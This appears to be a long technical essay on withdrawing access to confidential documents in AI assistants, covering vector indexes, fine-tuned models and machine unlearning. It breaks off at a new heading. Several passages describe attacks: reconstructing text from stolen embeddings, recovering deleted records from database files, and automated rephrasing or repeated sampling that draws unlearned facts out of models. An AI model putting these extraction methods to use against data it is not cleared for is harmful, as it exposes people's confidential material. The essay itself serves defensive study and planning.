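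On 100 real intensive-care records the score was below 0.01, because the model had learned from Wikipedia-like text and could not handle hospital shorthand. Further training on medical text raised the score to 0.077, and a different way of choosing words raised it to 0.232 on the records set aside for that test.

A lab's notes probably resemble the hospital notes more than Wikipedia, since they are full of abbreviations, code names and numbers. An intruder would have to train a reconstruction model on similar text, which is possible for a determined intruder. The model recovered about half the surnames in a set of invented patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. Similarly, an intruder might recover the subject of an experiment from a project C document but not the exact learning rate. Chakraborttii and colleagues expect embeddings of source code to leak in the same way,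 but did not test any.

They also claim that an intruder doesn't need to know which model produced the embeddings, but their evidence is thin. They used three other embedding models to measure how similar the reconstructed texts were to the originals. That doesn't test whether the method can read those models' embeddings. They report a score of 0.020 for embeddings from an OpenAI model. A lab that uses its own private embedding model may therefore be better protected than their claim implies, at least until somebody obtains that model too.

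Many systems also store the passage's text beside its embedding, because the assistant needs the text for its prompt. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, the database in which ChromaDB keeps its records, frees deleted rows for reuse without wiping them. They are concerned about encryption keys, but the same should be true of text, and an intruder who found the text could read it without having to reconstruct it from the embedding.

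All of this requires access to the storage. The 35 researchers who lose access to project C could not do it through the assistant, because the search interface hides deleted records. System administrators, employees of a cloud provider, anyone able to read a backup, and an intruder who has reached the servers could. Copying the files directly also bypasses the search service, so it doesn't appear in that service's log.

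### Does a deleted record still shape the results?

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026), which Chakraborttii also co-wrote, makes a broader claim. It argues that a deleted record leaves a lasting imprint on the links around it, and that anyone who can query the index can detect this imprint without access to storage. If this is right, a lab could never delete a document cleanly from an HNSW index without special repairs.

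The researchers put 500 invented personal records into ChromaDB and chose 18 to delete. For each one, they found a question that returned that record first, noted the top five results, deleted the record and asked again. Repeating this with three random starting points gave 54 comparisons. They defined drift as the distance between the average embedding of the top five results before the deletion and the average after it. The median drift was 0.1522. As a control, they deleted a record from the same cluster that was not among the top five, and the median drift was 0.0412. Deleting the top record caused more drift than the control in 53 of the 54 comparisons.

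A perfect deletion would produce the same pattern. Suppose the index removes the record x without a trace. The other four results stay, the record r that used to rank sixth moves up, and the drift is

|x − r| / 5

A drift of 0.1522 then means that x and r are 0.761 apart. The embeddings in the experiment all have length 1, and for such embeddings

|x − r|² = 2 − 2 cos θ

which gives a cosine of 0.71. That is an ordinary degree of similarity between two short records on related subjects, so swapping one record for the next in line is enough to explain the whole figure. The researchers' own worked example has the same flaw. They use three results instead of five, get a drift of 0.188 and attribute it to distorted links, but dividing the distance between the deleted record and its replacement by three gives exactly that number.

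The researchers correctly define complete erasure as a state in which the results match those of an index that never contained the record. They rightly say this comparison index can't be observed in systems already in use, but anyone can build it in a laboratory. They built something very close to it when they tested rebuilding as a remedy, because they reconstructed the whole index from the surviving records. The drift was again 0.1522, with the same margin of error. The matching figures suggest that, for these questions, ordinary deletion gave much the same results as never having stored the record. The researchers take them as a sign that even a rebuild can't remove the record's imprint, but a graph built without the record has no imprint of it to keep.

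They report that their own repair method, which restores the links as they were before the record arrived, cut the drift to 0.0012. Under their stated formula, the replacement would then have to be almost identical to the deleted record, so they may have measured this figure against a different baseline. In another test, they added 2,500 new records close to a deleted one, and the old results vanished from the top of the list. But in any index, new records that fit a question better will push older ones down.

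The control's drift of 0.0412 deserves more attention than the researchers give it, because none of the top five results had been deleted and a perfect index would have shown no drift. Deleting one entry may have disturbed the search near it. That would fit the loss of accuracy that Yamashita and colleagues measured, but it would make search worse without exposing the text of the deleted record.

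Mukkuzhi and colleagues show that people can notice a deletion if they know what the results looked like before. With five well-chosen questions, they detected one 61.1 percent of the time, which isn't much better than guessing if half the cases were deletions. When the example lab deletes project C, a researcher who saved last month's answers can see that something has disappeared and roughly what it was about. No method of deletion prevents that. The lab can also use saved answers to check its own work. If the old questions still bring up the same results, the deletion has failed.

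### Compaction, rebuilding and destroyed keys

Compaction rewrites the stored files without the entries marked as deleted. Some databases do it automatically, but an administrator has to know what each run covers. DataStax's *Deletes and tombstones* explains that its database compacts a table and the table's indexes separately, so a command that clears deleted rows from the table leaves them in the index. When an administrator rebuilds an index, the old files stay beside the new ones until another compaction. Aerospike, another database company, tells customers that deleted records can stay on disk for a long time when a system has little work to do, because the clean-up also slows down. This would apply to an index for a closed project.

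Rebuilding is easier to check, since the new file contains only what somebody put into it. It is also faster than its reputation suggests. Malkov and Yashunin built an index of 10 million embeddings in three minutes on a 40-core server, and one of 200 million in between 42 minutes and 5.6 hours, depending on the quality they wanted. Those embeddings had 128 numbers each, so a lab's longer ones would take several times as long to index, but the lab doesn't need to recompute them. Without project C, the example lab has 12,000 passages left to index. Rebuilding time matters to an online shop whose stock changes every minute, but much less to a lab that closes a project a few times a year.

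A third remedy is to encrypt the records and destroy the key, which makes the stored data unreadable. Chakraborttii and colleagues give each user a separate key. When a deletion request arrives, their software encrypts that user's embeddings, discards the key and creates a new one for later records. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and 25 milliseconds for 5,000, so project C's 6,000 passages would take about 30 milliseconds. Rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds in the same comparison. The reconstruction score fell to zero after encryption.

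That comparison is unfair to rebuilding. The researchers count a rebuild as a failure because an intruder might have copied the old file beforehand, yet they concede that embeddings copied before the key changed stay readable too. Their software appears to encrypt the embeddings only at deletion, so earlier backups would hold them unencrypted. To make the backups unreadable by destroying a key, the lab would have to encrypt project C's index files under a separate key from the day it creates them and decrypt them only in the search server's memory.

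The method also depends on destroying the key. If the software keeps the key in an SQLite table and deletes the row, the key may survive in the unused part of the file, and anyone who finds it can read everything again. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware or wiping the memory that held them. Their own version is a software prototype, and they accept that an intruder with full control of the server could take a key from memory before the software discards it. The lab also has to consider backups of the key store. The encrypted embeddings stay in the graph as noise, and in the researchers' test search accuracy fell from 100 to 90.4 percent until somebody removed them, so the lab would eventually need to rebuild the index anyway.

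The software also produces a signed proof of deletion. It combines the user's ID, the labels of the old and new keys, and the time into a short code, which the organisation signs with its private key. An auditor can check that the organisation signed this statement and that nobody has altered it since. The auditor can't check that the statement is true, because the organisation that signs it is also the one that was supposed to destroy the key, and the signature would be just as valid if the organisation had kept a copy of the key. The proof works best as a tamper-resistant entry in the lab's own records, and the lab could sign a similar statement after a rebuild.

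### Copies outside the index

Deleting a passage from an index doesn't delete the original file, because the index holds copies. If the file stays where it was, the indexer may read it on its next run and put the passage back. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (Vilella and Ruffo, 2025) draws the same distinction for people who ask search engines to forget them, since a web page dropped from the results stays online.

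Databases often keep several replicas of an index on different machines, and a replica that missed the deletion can bring the passage back. According to a reply in the forum thread *Issue (Cache Invalidation?) with Bulk Deletion of Objects using Filters*, this can happen under Weaviate's default setting. Similarly, if a server fails in May and the lab restores its April backup, everything it deleted in between returns, along with the old permissions.

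Some assistants keep a cache of earlier answers and reuse one when a similar question arrives, instead of running the model again. The code of GPTCache, an open-source program of this kind, shows that it stores embeddings in its own HNSW index and deletes them by marking them as deleted. An answer about project C could therefore stay in the cache after the documents it came from are deleted. The cache could also give that answer to somebody who never had access to C, unless it checks permissions itself, because a reused answer bypasses the search filter. GPTCache also has a rebuild function that copies embeddings from the old index according to a list of IDs. If the list is out of date, such a rebuild could copy deleted entries into the new index.

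Chat transcripts are probably the largest store of copied text. If forty researchers each ask the assistant 25 questions per working day, the assistant will produce about 125,000 answers in six months, and many of the prompts will contain whole passages from project C. The lab can find those prompts if it logged which passages went into each one; otherwise it has to search the transcripts by content. Agents that keep notes between sessions also store this material, often paraphrased.

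Summaries of C and mentions of it in other documents are the hardest to trace, because nothing links them to C. A quarterly report with one line on C's main result has a different ID, a different owner and probably a wider ACL. The lab can look for such text by searching the 12,000 remaining passages with C's embeddings. This takes a few seconds, but the lab has to do it before deleting the embeddings. The search will find paraphrases of whole passages more reliably than a passing remark that C's approach failed. Even when no copy is left, a reader or a model may be able to infer a deleted fact from related entries. The same problem arises when developers try to switch off part of a model's knowledge.

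### Deleting project C

Labs have not published procedures for this, so the steps below are based on failures found in other software. The lab keeps the 300 original documents for the five remaining readers and must remove the documents' content from everything the other 35 people and the shared assistant can reach.

1. Change the permissions first, so that nobody reads C while the work is going on, and stop the shared indexer from reading C's folder.
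2. List the IDs of C's 6,000 passages. Use their embeddings to search the other projects, the transcripts and the agents' notes for close matches, and give the matches to the people who own those documents. An owner can delete the text, cut the relevant lines or narrow the ACL.
3. If the five people want an assistant, build them a separate index from the original files and encrypt it under its own key from the start.
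4. Build a new shared index from the current documents of projects A and B, and switch the assistant to it. Then delete the old index on every replica, including any old files that the rebuild left behind.
5. Empty the answer cache, end open chats that contain C's passages, and remove C's text from the 35 people's transcripts and from the agents' notes. Keep the audit trail of who received which passage.
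6. Find every backup that contains C. Where the lab encrypted a backup under a key that covers nothing else, destroy the key, and otherwise note the date on which the backup expires. Keep the list of deleted IDs next to the backups, so that anyone who restores one can delete the passages again before the assistant uses it.
7. Ask somebody who took no part in the deletion to check it. That person should count the embeddings in the new index, which should come to 12,000, look up a sample of C's IDs in the files themselves, and ask the assistant some old questions about C. Silence from the assistant alone would prove little, since soft deletion produces the same silence.
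8. Write down what the lab deleted, who did it, who checked it and which copies remain, and have both people sign.

The index work would take an afternoon, and most of the remaining effort would go into transcripts and other people's documents. The backups determine when the deletion is complete. If the lab keeps them for ninety days and has no separate encryption key to destroy, project C remains recoverable for ninety days after the last backup that included the old index. The lab should give the end of that period as the date when the documents were gone.

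## What happens to a fine-tuned model when permissions change?

Changing permissions doesn't change a fine-tuned model's weights. If a lab fine-tunes its assistant on project C and then closes the project, the model can still answer questions about C for anyone allowed to use it. The lab can change who may use the model or replace it, but it can't set permissions on only what the model learned from C, because that knowledge isn't stored in a separate part of the weights.

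### Why an ACL can't follow a document into the weights

In an index, each passage is a separate record with its own copy of the ACL, so a search can skip one passage and return the next. Training on a document instead shifts all the model's weights a little, without creating a separate record. The size of each shift depends on how earlier documents have already changed the weights.

A model with a single weight shows the difficulty. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the lab trains on two documents. The model predicts the first document best when the weight is 4 and the second best when it is 10, and the slope of the error is the current weight minus the best one. Training on the first document moves the weight to

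0 − 0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2

and training on the second then moves it to

2 − 0.5 × (2 − 10) = 6

To withdraw the first document, the lab might subtract the 2 it added, leaving 4. But if the lab had trained only on the second document, the weight would be 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 10) = 5. The second document added 4 instead of 5 because the first had already moved the weight part of the way to 10. A real model has billions of weights and goes through thousands of training steps, so even a complete log of every shift wouldn't let the lab remove one document's effect exactly by subtraction.

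The lab could instead check the model's answers before the user reads them. But an answer generated from weights has no label showing which documents it draws on, so the checking software would have to judge from the wording whether the answer reveals something about project A. Even with the original passages, filters that infer permissions from language do worse than filters that compare IDs, and here the software would have only a paraphrase.

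That leaves one permission for the whole model. If T is the set of documents the lab trained the model on, and R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, then

permitted users = the people who are in R(d) for every d in T

A single document that few people may read therefore limits who may use what the model learned from all the others. If a training set has 900 documents and the lab adds one memo that only three people may read, at most three people may use the finished model.

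Ordinary access lists don't enforce this rule, because a user needs to match only one entry. If an administrator puts the groups for projects A, B and C on the model's list, a member of any one group can use the model. The lab has to create a separate group of people who belong to all three and update it whenever someone joins or leaves one of the projects.

A fine-tuned model may have picked up only the tone and layout of some of its training documents. Calling it a copy of them probably overstates the risk if it was tuned to write minutes in the house style. But the lab can't tell from the weights which facts a model retained, and testing it with questions shows only what those questions bring out. For material that would hurt the lab if it leaked, the cautious assumption is that the model retained all of it.

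### A model for every mix of clearances

A lab that wants everyone to have a fine-tuned assistant could train several, each on a different set of projects. With k projects, each one is either in a model's training set or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^k combinations. Leaving out the model trained on no project at all, the number of models is

2^k − 1

For the example lab's three projects, this is 7: one for each project, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three together. For ten projects, it is 1,023.

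With all seven models in place, withdrawing access is easy. When Dana moves from project A to project B, an administrator switches her from the model for A to the model for B, and no retraining is needed. Adding documents takes more work. With k projects, each project's documents are in 2^(k−1) of the models, so a new report from project A has to be added to four of the seven, or to 512 of the 1,023 at a lab with ten projects.

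These numbers are upper limits, because a lab needs models only for the mixes that its staff have. Forty people can't have more than forty different mixes, and most of them probably work on one project each. But the first person with a new mix has to wait for the lab to train a model, and that person may be someone senior who has just taken charge of two projects.

A cheaper option is to train one model per project and let people switch between the models they are cleared for. But then no single model could compare project A's failed experiments with project B's, which is one of the more useful things an internal research assistant could do. Some researchers are trying to avoid this tradeoff by building models with parts that can be switched on or off for each user.

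### Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning

The best-documented service of this kind is Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, which lets a company fine-tune language models on its own SharePoint files and build assistants, called agents, with those models. It has been available only to customers with at least 5,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

In the version Microsoft documented in January 2026, the person building a model first chose the security groups that would use it. The software then left out of the training set any files those groups couldn't read, and suggested other groups that would allow more files in. Choosing the groups first is right for a model with one permission, because the audience determines which documents can be included. If the builder chooses several groups, the only safe rule is that all of them must be able to read a file, but the instructions don't make clear whether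 the software requires this or accepts a file that only one group can read.

The software made this check once, before training. Microsoft warned that if the company later narrowed the permissions on a training file, the change did not reach the model, and an administrator had to edit the model's own permissions. This is simple to do in the admin centre, where an administrator can change the published model's groups or remove the model. But the administrator has to know that the file was in the training set, and the person who changed the file's permissions may not know that.

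In January Microsoft recommended that customers "treat each model as a copy of the trained data". By June the company had removed that advice from its FAQ, along with the rest of the security section, although the technical reason for the advice still applied.

According to Microsoft's May 2026 guide for administrators, tuning an agent also creates a snapshot, a copy of the chosen SharePoint files whose permissions reflect the ACLs at that moment. Microsoft says that the snapshot doesn't pick up later edits to the files or follow the originals' data loss prevention rules, which stop staff from sending confidential material to the wrong place, or their retention rules, which govern how long a company keeps a document. Under the guide, tuning data can be kept for up to two years, so a file that a company's own rules delete after a year could remain in the snapshot for another year. The guide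 gives no such limit for the model, so the model might outlast the copy that would show what went into it.

Withdrawing the whole agent is simpler. An administrator can block it immediately, and deleting it also deletes the fine-tuned model and the snapshot. The owner decides whom to share the agent with and can change this at any time. As the guide describes it, an owner could add a colleague who was never allowed to read the training files.

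Microsoft has given conflicting answers on whether users can get information they aren't cleared for. In June it wrote that tuned agents honour the ACLs of their training data and return only information that the user is authorised to access. But according to the guide from a month earlier, permissions are fixed at the time of tuning. One explanation is that tuned agents can also look up live company documents, and those searches do follow each user's current permissions. Microsoft's promise is believable for text that the agent looks up, but the company describes no mechanism that could enforce it for knowledge in the weights.

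Microsoft also suggests using reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others, to teach a model to avoid retrieving from sensitive sources such as documents with ACLs. This could make such retrieval rarer, but a trained preference can fail on an unusual question, while a permission check should work regardless of the question. The advice to users in January was not to ask fine-tuned agents for information that should be confidential. A company can't rely on someone whose access it has just withdrawn to follow that advice.

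The guide for administrators contradicts itself on whether disabling tuning stops people from using agents that are already tuned. One passage says it does, and another says those agents keep working. An administrator who disabled tuning to contain a leak might leave the leaking agent running, so blocking the agent itself is safer.

Microsoft then paused the service. According to a company notice reproduced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a page on the site of the IT services firm itelio, tuning would stop by 20 August 2026 and Microsoft would discard any unfinished runs. Agents with fine-tuned models would continue to use them. Microsoft planned to preview a new tuning service in its Copilot Studio software in September and release it generally in December, but would not move existing agents to it automatically.

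During the pause, a customer could still use its tuned models but could not retrain them there. If a permission changed, the customer could only narrow the model's audience or delete it. Microsoft tells customers that they must retrain a model if a person whose data was in the training set makes a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. During the pause, a customer with such a request would have had to give up the model unless it could redo the training elsewhere.

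Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), a product announcement from June, describes models that take on a company's existing permissions, so that nobody can use a model without having had access to the data behind it. This promise matches the one-permission rule. It is unclear whether it refers to access at the time of training or access now, which matters for someone who has changed teams. The system also keeps learning from each interaction, which adds to the training data and could narrow the set of people who may use the model without anyone noticing.

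EY, the accounting firm, is tuning an agent in this system for 75,000 tax professionals. Only knowledge that all 75,000 are allowed to see, such as general tax expertise, belongs in the weights. The agent would have to look up anything about a particular client, with a permission check on every search.

### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, commercial language models had only read classified documents to answer questions. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in data centres accredited for secret work, on a copy of the company's model, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see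 classified material only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Pentagon would first test the approach on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

These safeguards control where training happens and who handles the documents, but not who may question the finished model. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information from it that they weren't cleared to have. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, since the models would be for military use only.

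Fortune gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and isn't supposed to learn about covert sources in China. If the Pentagon trained the model on reports about those sources, limiting the documents available to her would no longer protect them.

Three fine-tuned models would cover the three main US classification levels, because a person cleared for top secret is also cleared for secret and confidential material. Need-to-know rules would take more models, because an analyst with a top secret clearance for Iraq has no right to the files on China. The number of possible combinations of permissions grows with every subject that agencies keep apart.

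Mehta's objection depends on how widely each model would be shared. It wouldn't apply to a model trained on surveillance images and used only by a unit cleared for all of them. The reports don't specify how many models the Pentagon wants or who would use each one, and they rely on unnamed official sources describing a plan still under discussion. But there is a financial incentive to share models, because a classified training run is expensive and each extra user spreads the cost.

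### What the lab can do

When somebody loses access to part of what a model was trained on, the lab has four options.

The lab can restrict who uses the fine-tuned model, which takes minutes and is the only option that leaves the model intact for people who are still cleared. Anyone removed loses the whole model, including its help with projects they are still allowed to read about. The lab also has to find the indirect routes to the model. If a planning tool sends it questions through a service account, everyone who uses the tool can still query the model, including people removed from the model's own user list.

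The lab can retire the fine-tuned model and go back to the unmodified one with a document index. It then loses the benefit of training on every project, which may be small for facts that people can look up and larger for unwritten know-how. C3 AI's coding test, on which retrieval alone did badly, is an example of the second case.

The lab can retrain the model from a checkpoint saved before it used the documents. This is exact unlearning, because the resulting model was never trained on them. The work required depends on when the documents entered training. If the lab used them only in a final round of fine-tuning, it can repeat that round without them. Microsoft said in January that Copilot Tuning took up to 24 hours to prepare the data and up to 24 more to train, plus four or five batches of sample answers for experts to check. If the documents were part of a large model's original training,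 the lab would have to repeat a run that can take months, so confidential documents are best kept out of that run.

Most training mixes the documents in random order, which makes checkpoints from the middle of a run useless for this purpose. If a third of the documents are from project C, the chance that none of the first ten is from C is about (2/3)^10, or 2 percent. A lab could instead train in stages, one project at a time, and save a checkpoint after each. Removing the project at stage i of k then means going back to the checkpoint before it and repeating

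k − i stages

So removing the last of k projects requires no retraining, while removing the first requires retraining k − 1 stages. If all projects were equally likely to close, the average would be (k − 1) / 2 stages, which is one for three projects and 4.5 for ten. A lab that can guess which projects are likely to close should train on them last. However, a model trained in stages tends to lose some of what it learned in early stages as it trains on later ones.

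Retraining also produces a different model that may answer unrelated questions differently, so the lab has to repeat its quality and safety tests. Copilot Tuning did not support model versions in January, so a customer could not simply return to the previous model if the new one was worse.

The fourth option is unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to suppress particular knowledge. It takes much less compute than repeating a large training run, but it is hard to prove that the knowledge is gone.

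### Copies and descendants

None of these options is enough if the lab applies it to only one file. A training run usually saves many checkpoints, and every checkpoint saved after the model trained on its first document from project C contains some information from C. The lab may also run identical copies on several servers and keep compressed versions that store each weight with fewer digits. If another team has fine-tuned the assistant further, for instance to write code, that team's model may still be able to answer questions about project C.

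Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, is harder to trace. The smaller model shares none of the larger one's weights, and its list of training files includes none of project C's documents, yet it may have learned C's results from the answers. How much it learned depends on the questions. It probably learned little about C if the answers were about general programming, but it could have learned a lot if they came from six months of staff conversations.

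The safest rule is that only people with access to a model may access the models derived from it. This is stricter than necessary for many distilled models, but a lab that relaxes it has to work out what each one learned. To apply the rule, the lab needs a record of which model came from which, starting before the first copy is made.

Training also leaves text behind. When a company tunes an agent for expert questions, Microsoft's software generates test questions and answers from sample files. A test set for project C would make C's results unusually easy to read. Microsoft promises to delete the model and the snapshot when the agent is deleted. A lab's deletion list should also cover test sets, generated training examples and the logs of sample answers that developers read during training.

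Some copies will be outside the lab. OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors allow them to receive model checkpoints for some evaluations. If one of those checkpoints had been trained on a project that OpenAI later closed, the company would have to ask for it back or cut off access, and would depend on the assessor's word that no copy remained. If weights are stolen, the lab can't recall them.

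### Orders to delete models

Regulators in the United States have required a company to delete models built with data it allegedly misused. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete the former customers' photos and any models or algorithms it had developed in whole or in part with users' face data. It had 90 days to delete the models and then had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

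Later orders were similar. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms built with them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

The phrase "in whole or in part" matters most for a lab. Under such wording, one improperly held collection among many would be enough to require deleting the model, and probably the models made from it. Rite Aid's order also covered copies the company had given to others.

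These orders are weaker evidence about what is technically necessary. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built on wrongly obtained data. The aim was to take away the benefit, so a company could have had to give up a model even if engineers could remove the data from it. A lab that closes its own project holds the documents lawfully, so nobody would order it to delete anything. The orders are more relevant to a lab that trained on a partner's confidential files without permission, or on documents a new employee brought from a rival.

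### The three events with a fine-tuned assistant

The example lab trained its assistant on all 900 documents and gave all forty people access, which violated need-to-know from the first day. Dana could ask it about project B while she still worked on A. Only people cleared for all three projects should have had access, and at a lab where most researchers work on one project, that may be only a few managers.

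When Dana moves from project A to project B, the lab removes her from A's group and adds her to B's on the same day. If both groups can use the same fine-tuned model, she keeps her access to it, including what it learned from A. The lab can take her off the model entirely, but then she would lose its help with B just when she is new to the project. If the lab had trained one model per project, it could switch her from one to the other in a minute.

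When project C closes, thirty-five people lose their clearance for it, so the lab has to shut them out of the model, even for questions about A and B. The five who are still cleared for C may keep using the model only if they are also cleared for A and B. To give the others a fine-tuned assistant again, the lab should block the old model at once, go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning and train on the 600 documents from A and B. At the speeds Microsoft gives, this would take up to two days, plus the time for labelling and tests. The lab then has to delete the old model's checkpoints and whatever it built from them, or restrict them to the five.

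When the assistant loses its clearance for project B, narrowing the audience doesn't help. All the staff on B may still read its documents, but the model must no longer contain them. The lab has to retire it or retrain it once more, this time on project A alone. If the lab had trained in stages in the order A, B, C, it could have used the checkpoint saved after B when C closed and the one saved after A when B was withdrawn, with no new training. In the reverse order, it would have to repeat two stages when C closed and one when B was withdrawn. Either way, the remaining assistant contains only project A, and Dana is no longer allowed to use it.

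## Can unlearning remove knowledge from a model's weights?

Nobody has shown that unlearning can reliably remove knowledge from a model's weights. Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it stops giving out certain information. The usual methods stop it from answering plain questions, but researchers often get the information back by rephrasing the questions or briefly retraining the model on related material, so it must still have been in the weights. Some defences published in 2026 resist retraining far better, though so far mainly in their developers' own tests. Whether unlearning is good enough for a lab depends on what the people who lost access can still do with the model.

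Unlearning changes a model for all its users. It doesn't suit Dana's move, because her old teammates still need the assistant's knowledge of project A. It could suit the closing of project C, if the five remaining readers kept the old model and everyone else got an unlearned copy. It could also be suitable when the assistant loses its clearance for project B.

### What would count as removal

Suppose the lab trained its assistant on all 900 documents and wants to remove the 300 from project C. The accepted yardstick is the model that the lab would have got by training on the other 600. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same documents produce slightly different weights. The definition of exact unlearning therefore compares the whole range of models that each procedure could produce. If D is the full set of training documents and F is the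 part to remove (the forget set), unlearning is exact when

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

For neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close. In the version that *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) sets out, the following must hold for every set S of possible models:

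Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. If 20 percent of retrained models would answer a certain question about project C correctly, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the share of unlearned models that do so must be between 18.1 and 22.1 percent, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

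A lab would have a guarantee if it knew ε and δ for its unlearning method. But according to the competition report, these values are generally unknown for the approximate methods in use, so the lab has to rely on tests.

These definitions assume an opponent who can inspect the weights. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) describes a looser definition for an opponent who sees only the model's outputs. A method could meet the looser definition but fail the stricter one, which matters if anyone outside the cleared group can obtain the weights.

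*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that a model that never saw a document may still answer questions about it correctly by generalising from other material. By the retraining yardstick, the unlearned model should then answer them too. If project C confirmed something that every textbook states, the assistant should still state it.

Many techniques called unlearning aim to change a model's answers rather than remove knowledge from its weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should mean only matching a model retrained without the data, and that teaching a model to refuse, or to give a particular answer less often, is output control. The distinction affects how test results should be interpreted. TOFU, a common benchmark built on invented authors, originally compared the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies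 dropped the comparison and checked only whether the model still gave the answer, a test that a model could pass by refusing every question.

### How the main methods change the weights

The oldest approach, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability p that the model gives to each stretch of text, and gradient ascent lowers it for the removed documents by minimising

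L_GA = average over F of log p

This loss has no lower limit. It is −0.7 when p is 0.5, −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −9.2 when p is 0.0001, so the method keeps lowering p long after the model has stopped producing the text.

Nor does gradient ascent retrace the path that training took. In the one-weight example, training on two documents moved the weight to 6, and training on the second document alone would have moved it to 5. The weight that suited the first document best was 4. Gradient ascent on that document moves the weight away from 4, so the first step gives

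6 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 7

This is further from 5 than before. The next two steps give 8.5 and 10.75. The growth is slower in a language model, but *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that in tests on TOFU it soon reduced the model's general ability to zero and made it generate gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same text:

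L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The setting β is a positive number chosen in advance. This loss can't fall below zero. Each of its steps equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀

With β = 1, the multiplier falls from 1 at the start to 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value and 0.02 when it is a hundredth, so the push fades as the text becomes unlikely. Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when removing half or more of TOFU's authors, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth.

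Developers usually add a second term to either loss, which trains the model in the ordinary way on material it should keep:

total loss = L_forget + λ × L_retain

A larger λ protects the kept material better and weakens the removal.

A third method, representation misdirection (RMU), works on the numbers that a model computes for each word while it processes text. If h(t) is the list of numbers for word t at some layer, u is a random direction and c is a scale, RMU minimises

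L_RMU = average over F of the sum over t of |h(t) − c·u|²

Some developers train the model so that, when the removed topic comes up, its later layers receive something close to a fixed random signal instead of the usual representation. A separate term in the training loss keeps the representations of other text near their old values. Other developers train the model to reply "I don't know" or to give wrong answers.

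These losses all reduce disclosure, but none involves a model retrained without the documents. A method can therefore score well without getting any closer to that model.

### People who can only ask questions

Most of the 35 people who lose access to project C would have only a chat window. Standard tests put each question to the model once, in plain words, which understates what a persistent person can get. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 400 TOFU questions after applying each of seven unlearning methods. When asked directly, the model revealed the answer in at most 4.75 percent of cases, whichever method was used. A second language model then rewrote each question up to 4,220 times, building on the versions that drew out the most, and the success rates rose to between 8.25 and 60 percent. One version of the model, which had learned to say "I don't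 know", went from 0 to 22 percent.

The search also changed the ranking of the methods. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, leaked less than NPO under direct questions (2 percent against 4.75) but much more under the search (60 percent against 36.25). A lab that chose between them on the standard score would have picked the one that leaked more under the search.

On 100 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the share of correct answers rose from 21–32 percent to 31–93 percent, depending on the method. These gains may overstate how much knowledge remained in the weights, because the model rewriting the prompts knew the correct answer and worked towards it. With thousands of attempts, it might be able to steer any model to the right one of four options. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the material would show how much of the 93 percent came from the weights.

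The objection applies less to simply repeating a prompt. SimNPO's rate on TOFU rose from 2 to 18.5 percent when the researchers drew ten replies to the same prompt, and to 45.25 percent when they drew a thousand. A stranger couldn't tell which of a thousand replies was right, but someone who had worked on project C and half remembered the result might recognise it.

When an assistant works as an agent, reasoning in steps and using tools, its users can read more than its final answer. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on the details of 5,000 invented people (birth date, address, occupation and employer) and applied twenty published methods to remove 1,000 of them. They then ran the model as an agent and checked six kinds of text, including its reasoning, the results its tools returned, its final answer and a summary requested afterwards. They counted a leak if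 the removed detail appeared in any of these.

None of the twenty methods was shown to remove the details. Some models still gave them when asked, a failure that ordinary benchmarks would also have caught. Others stopped working properly as agents, or failed to match a model retrained without the 1,000 people. With one refusal-based method, the model did not reveal the details when questioned, but Yu and colleagues could not verify that they had been removed. The only intervention that achieved selective forgetting garbles the question before it reaches the model, so it leaves the weights unchanged. The best-ranked method also differed between base models, so a published ranking is a poor guide for a lab with its own model.

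These leak rates are minimums, because the researchers used a fixed list of questions and didn't follow up on partial answers. They also tested the agent with the same details in its prompt or document store instead of its weights. It leaked on 22 to 86 percent of questions, but standard benchmarks showed no leak because they test only the weights. Unlearning project C therefore doesn't withdraw access from anyone whose searches still reach it in the assistant's index.

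### People who can retrain the model

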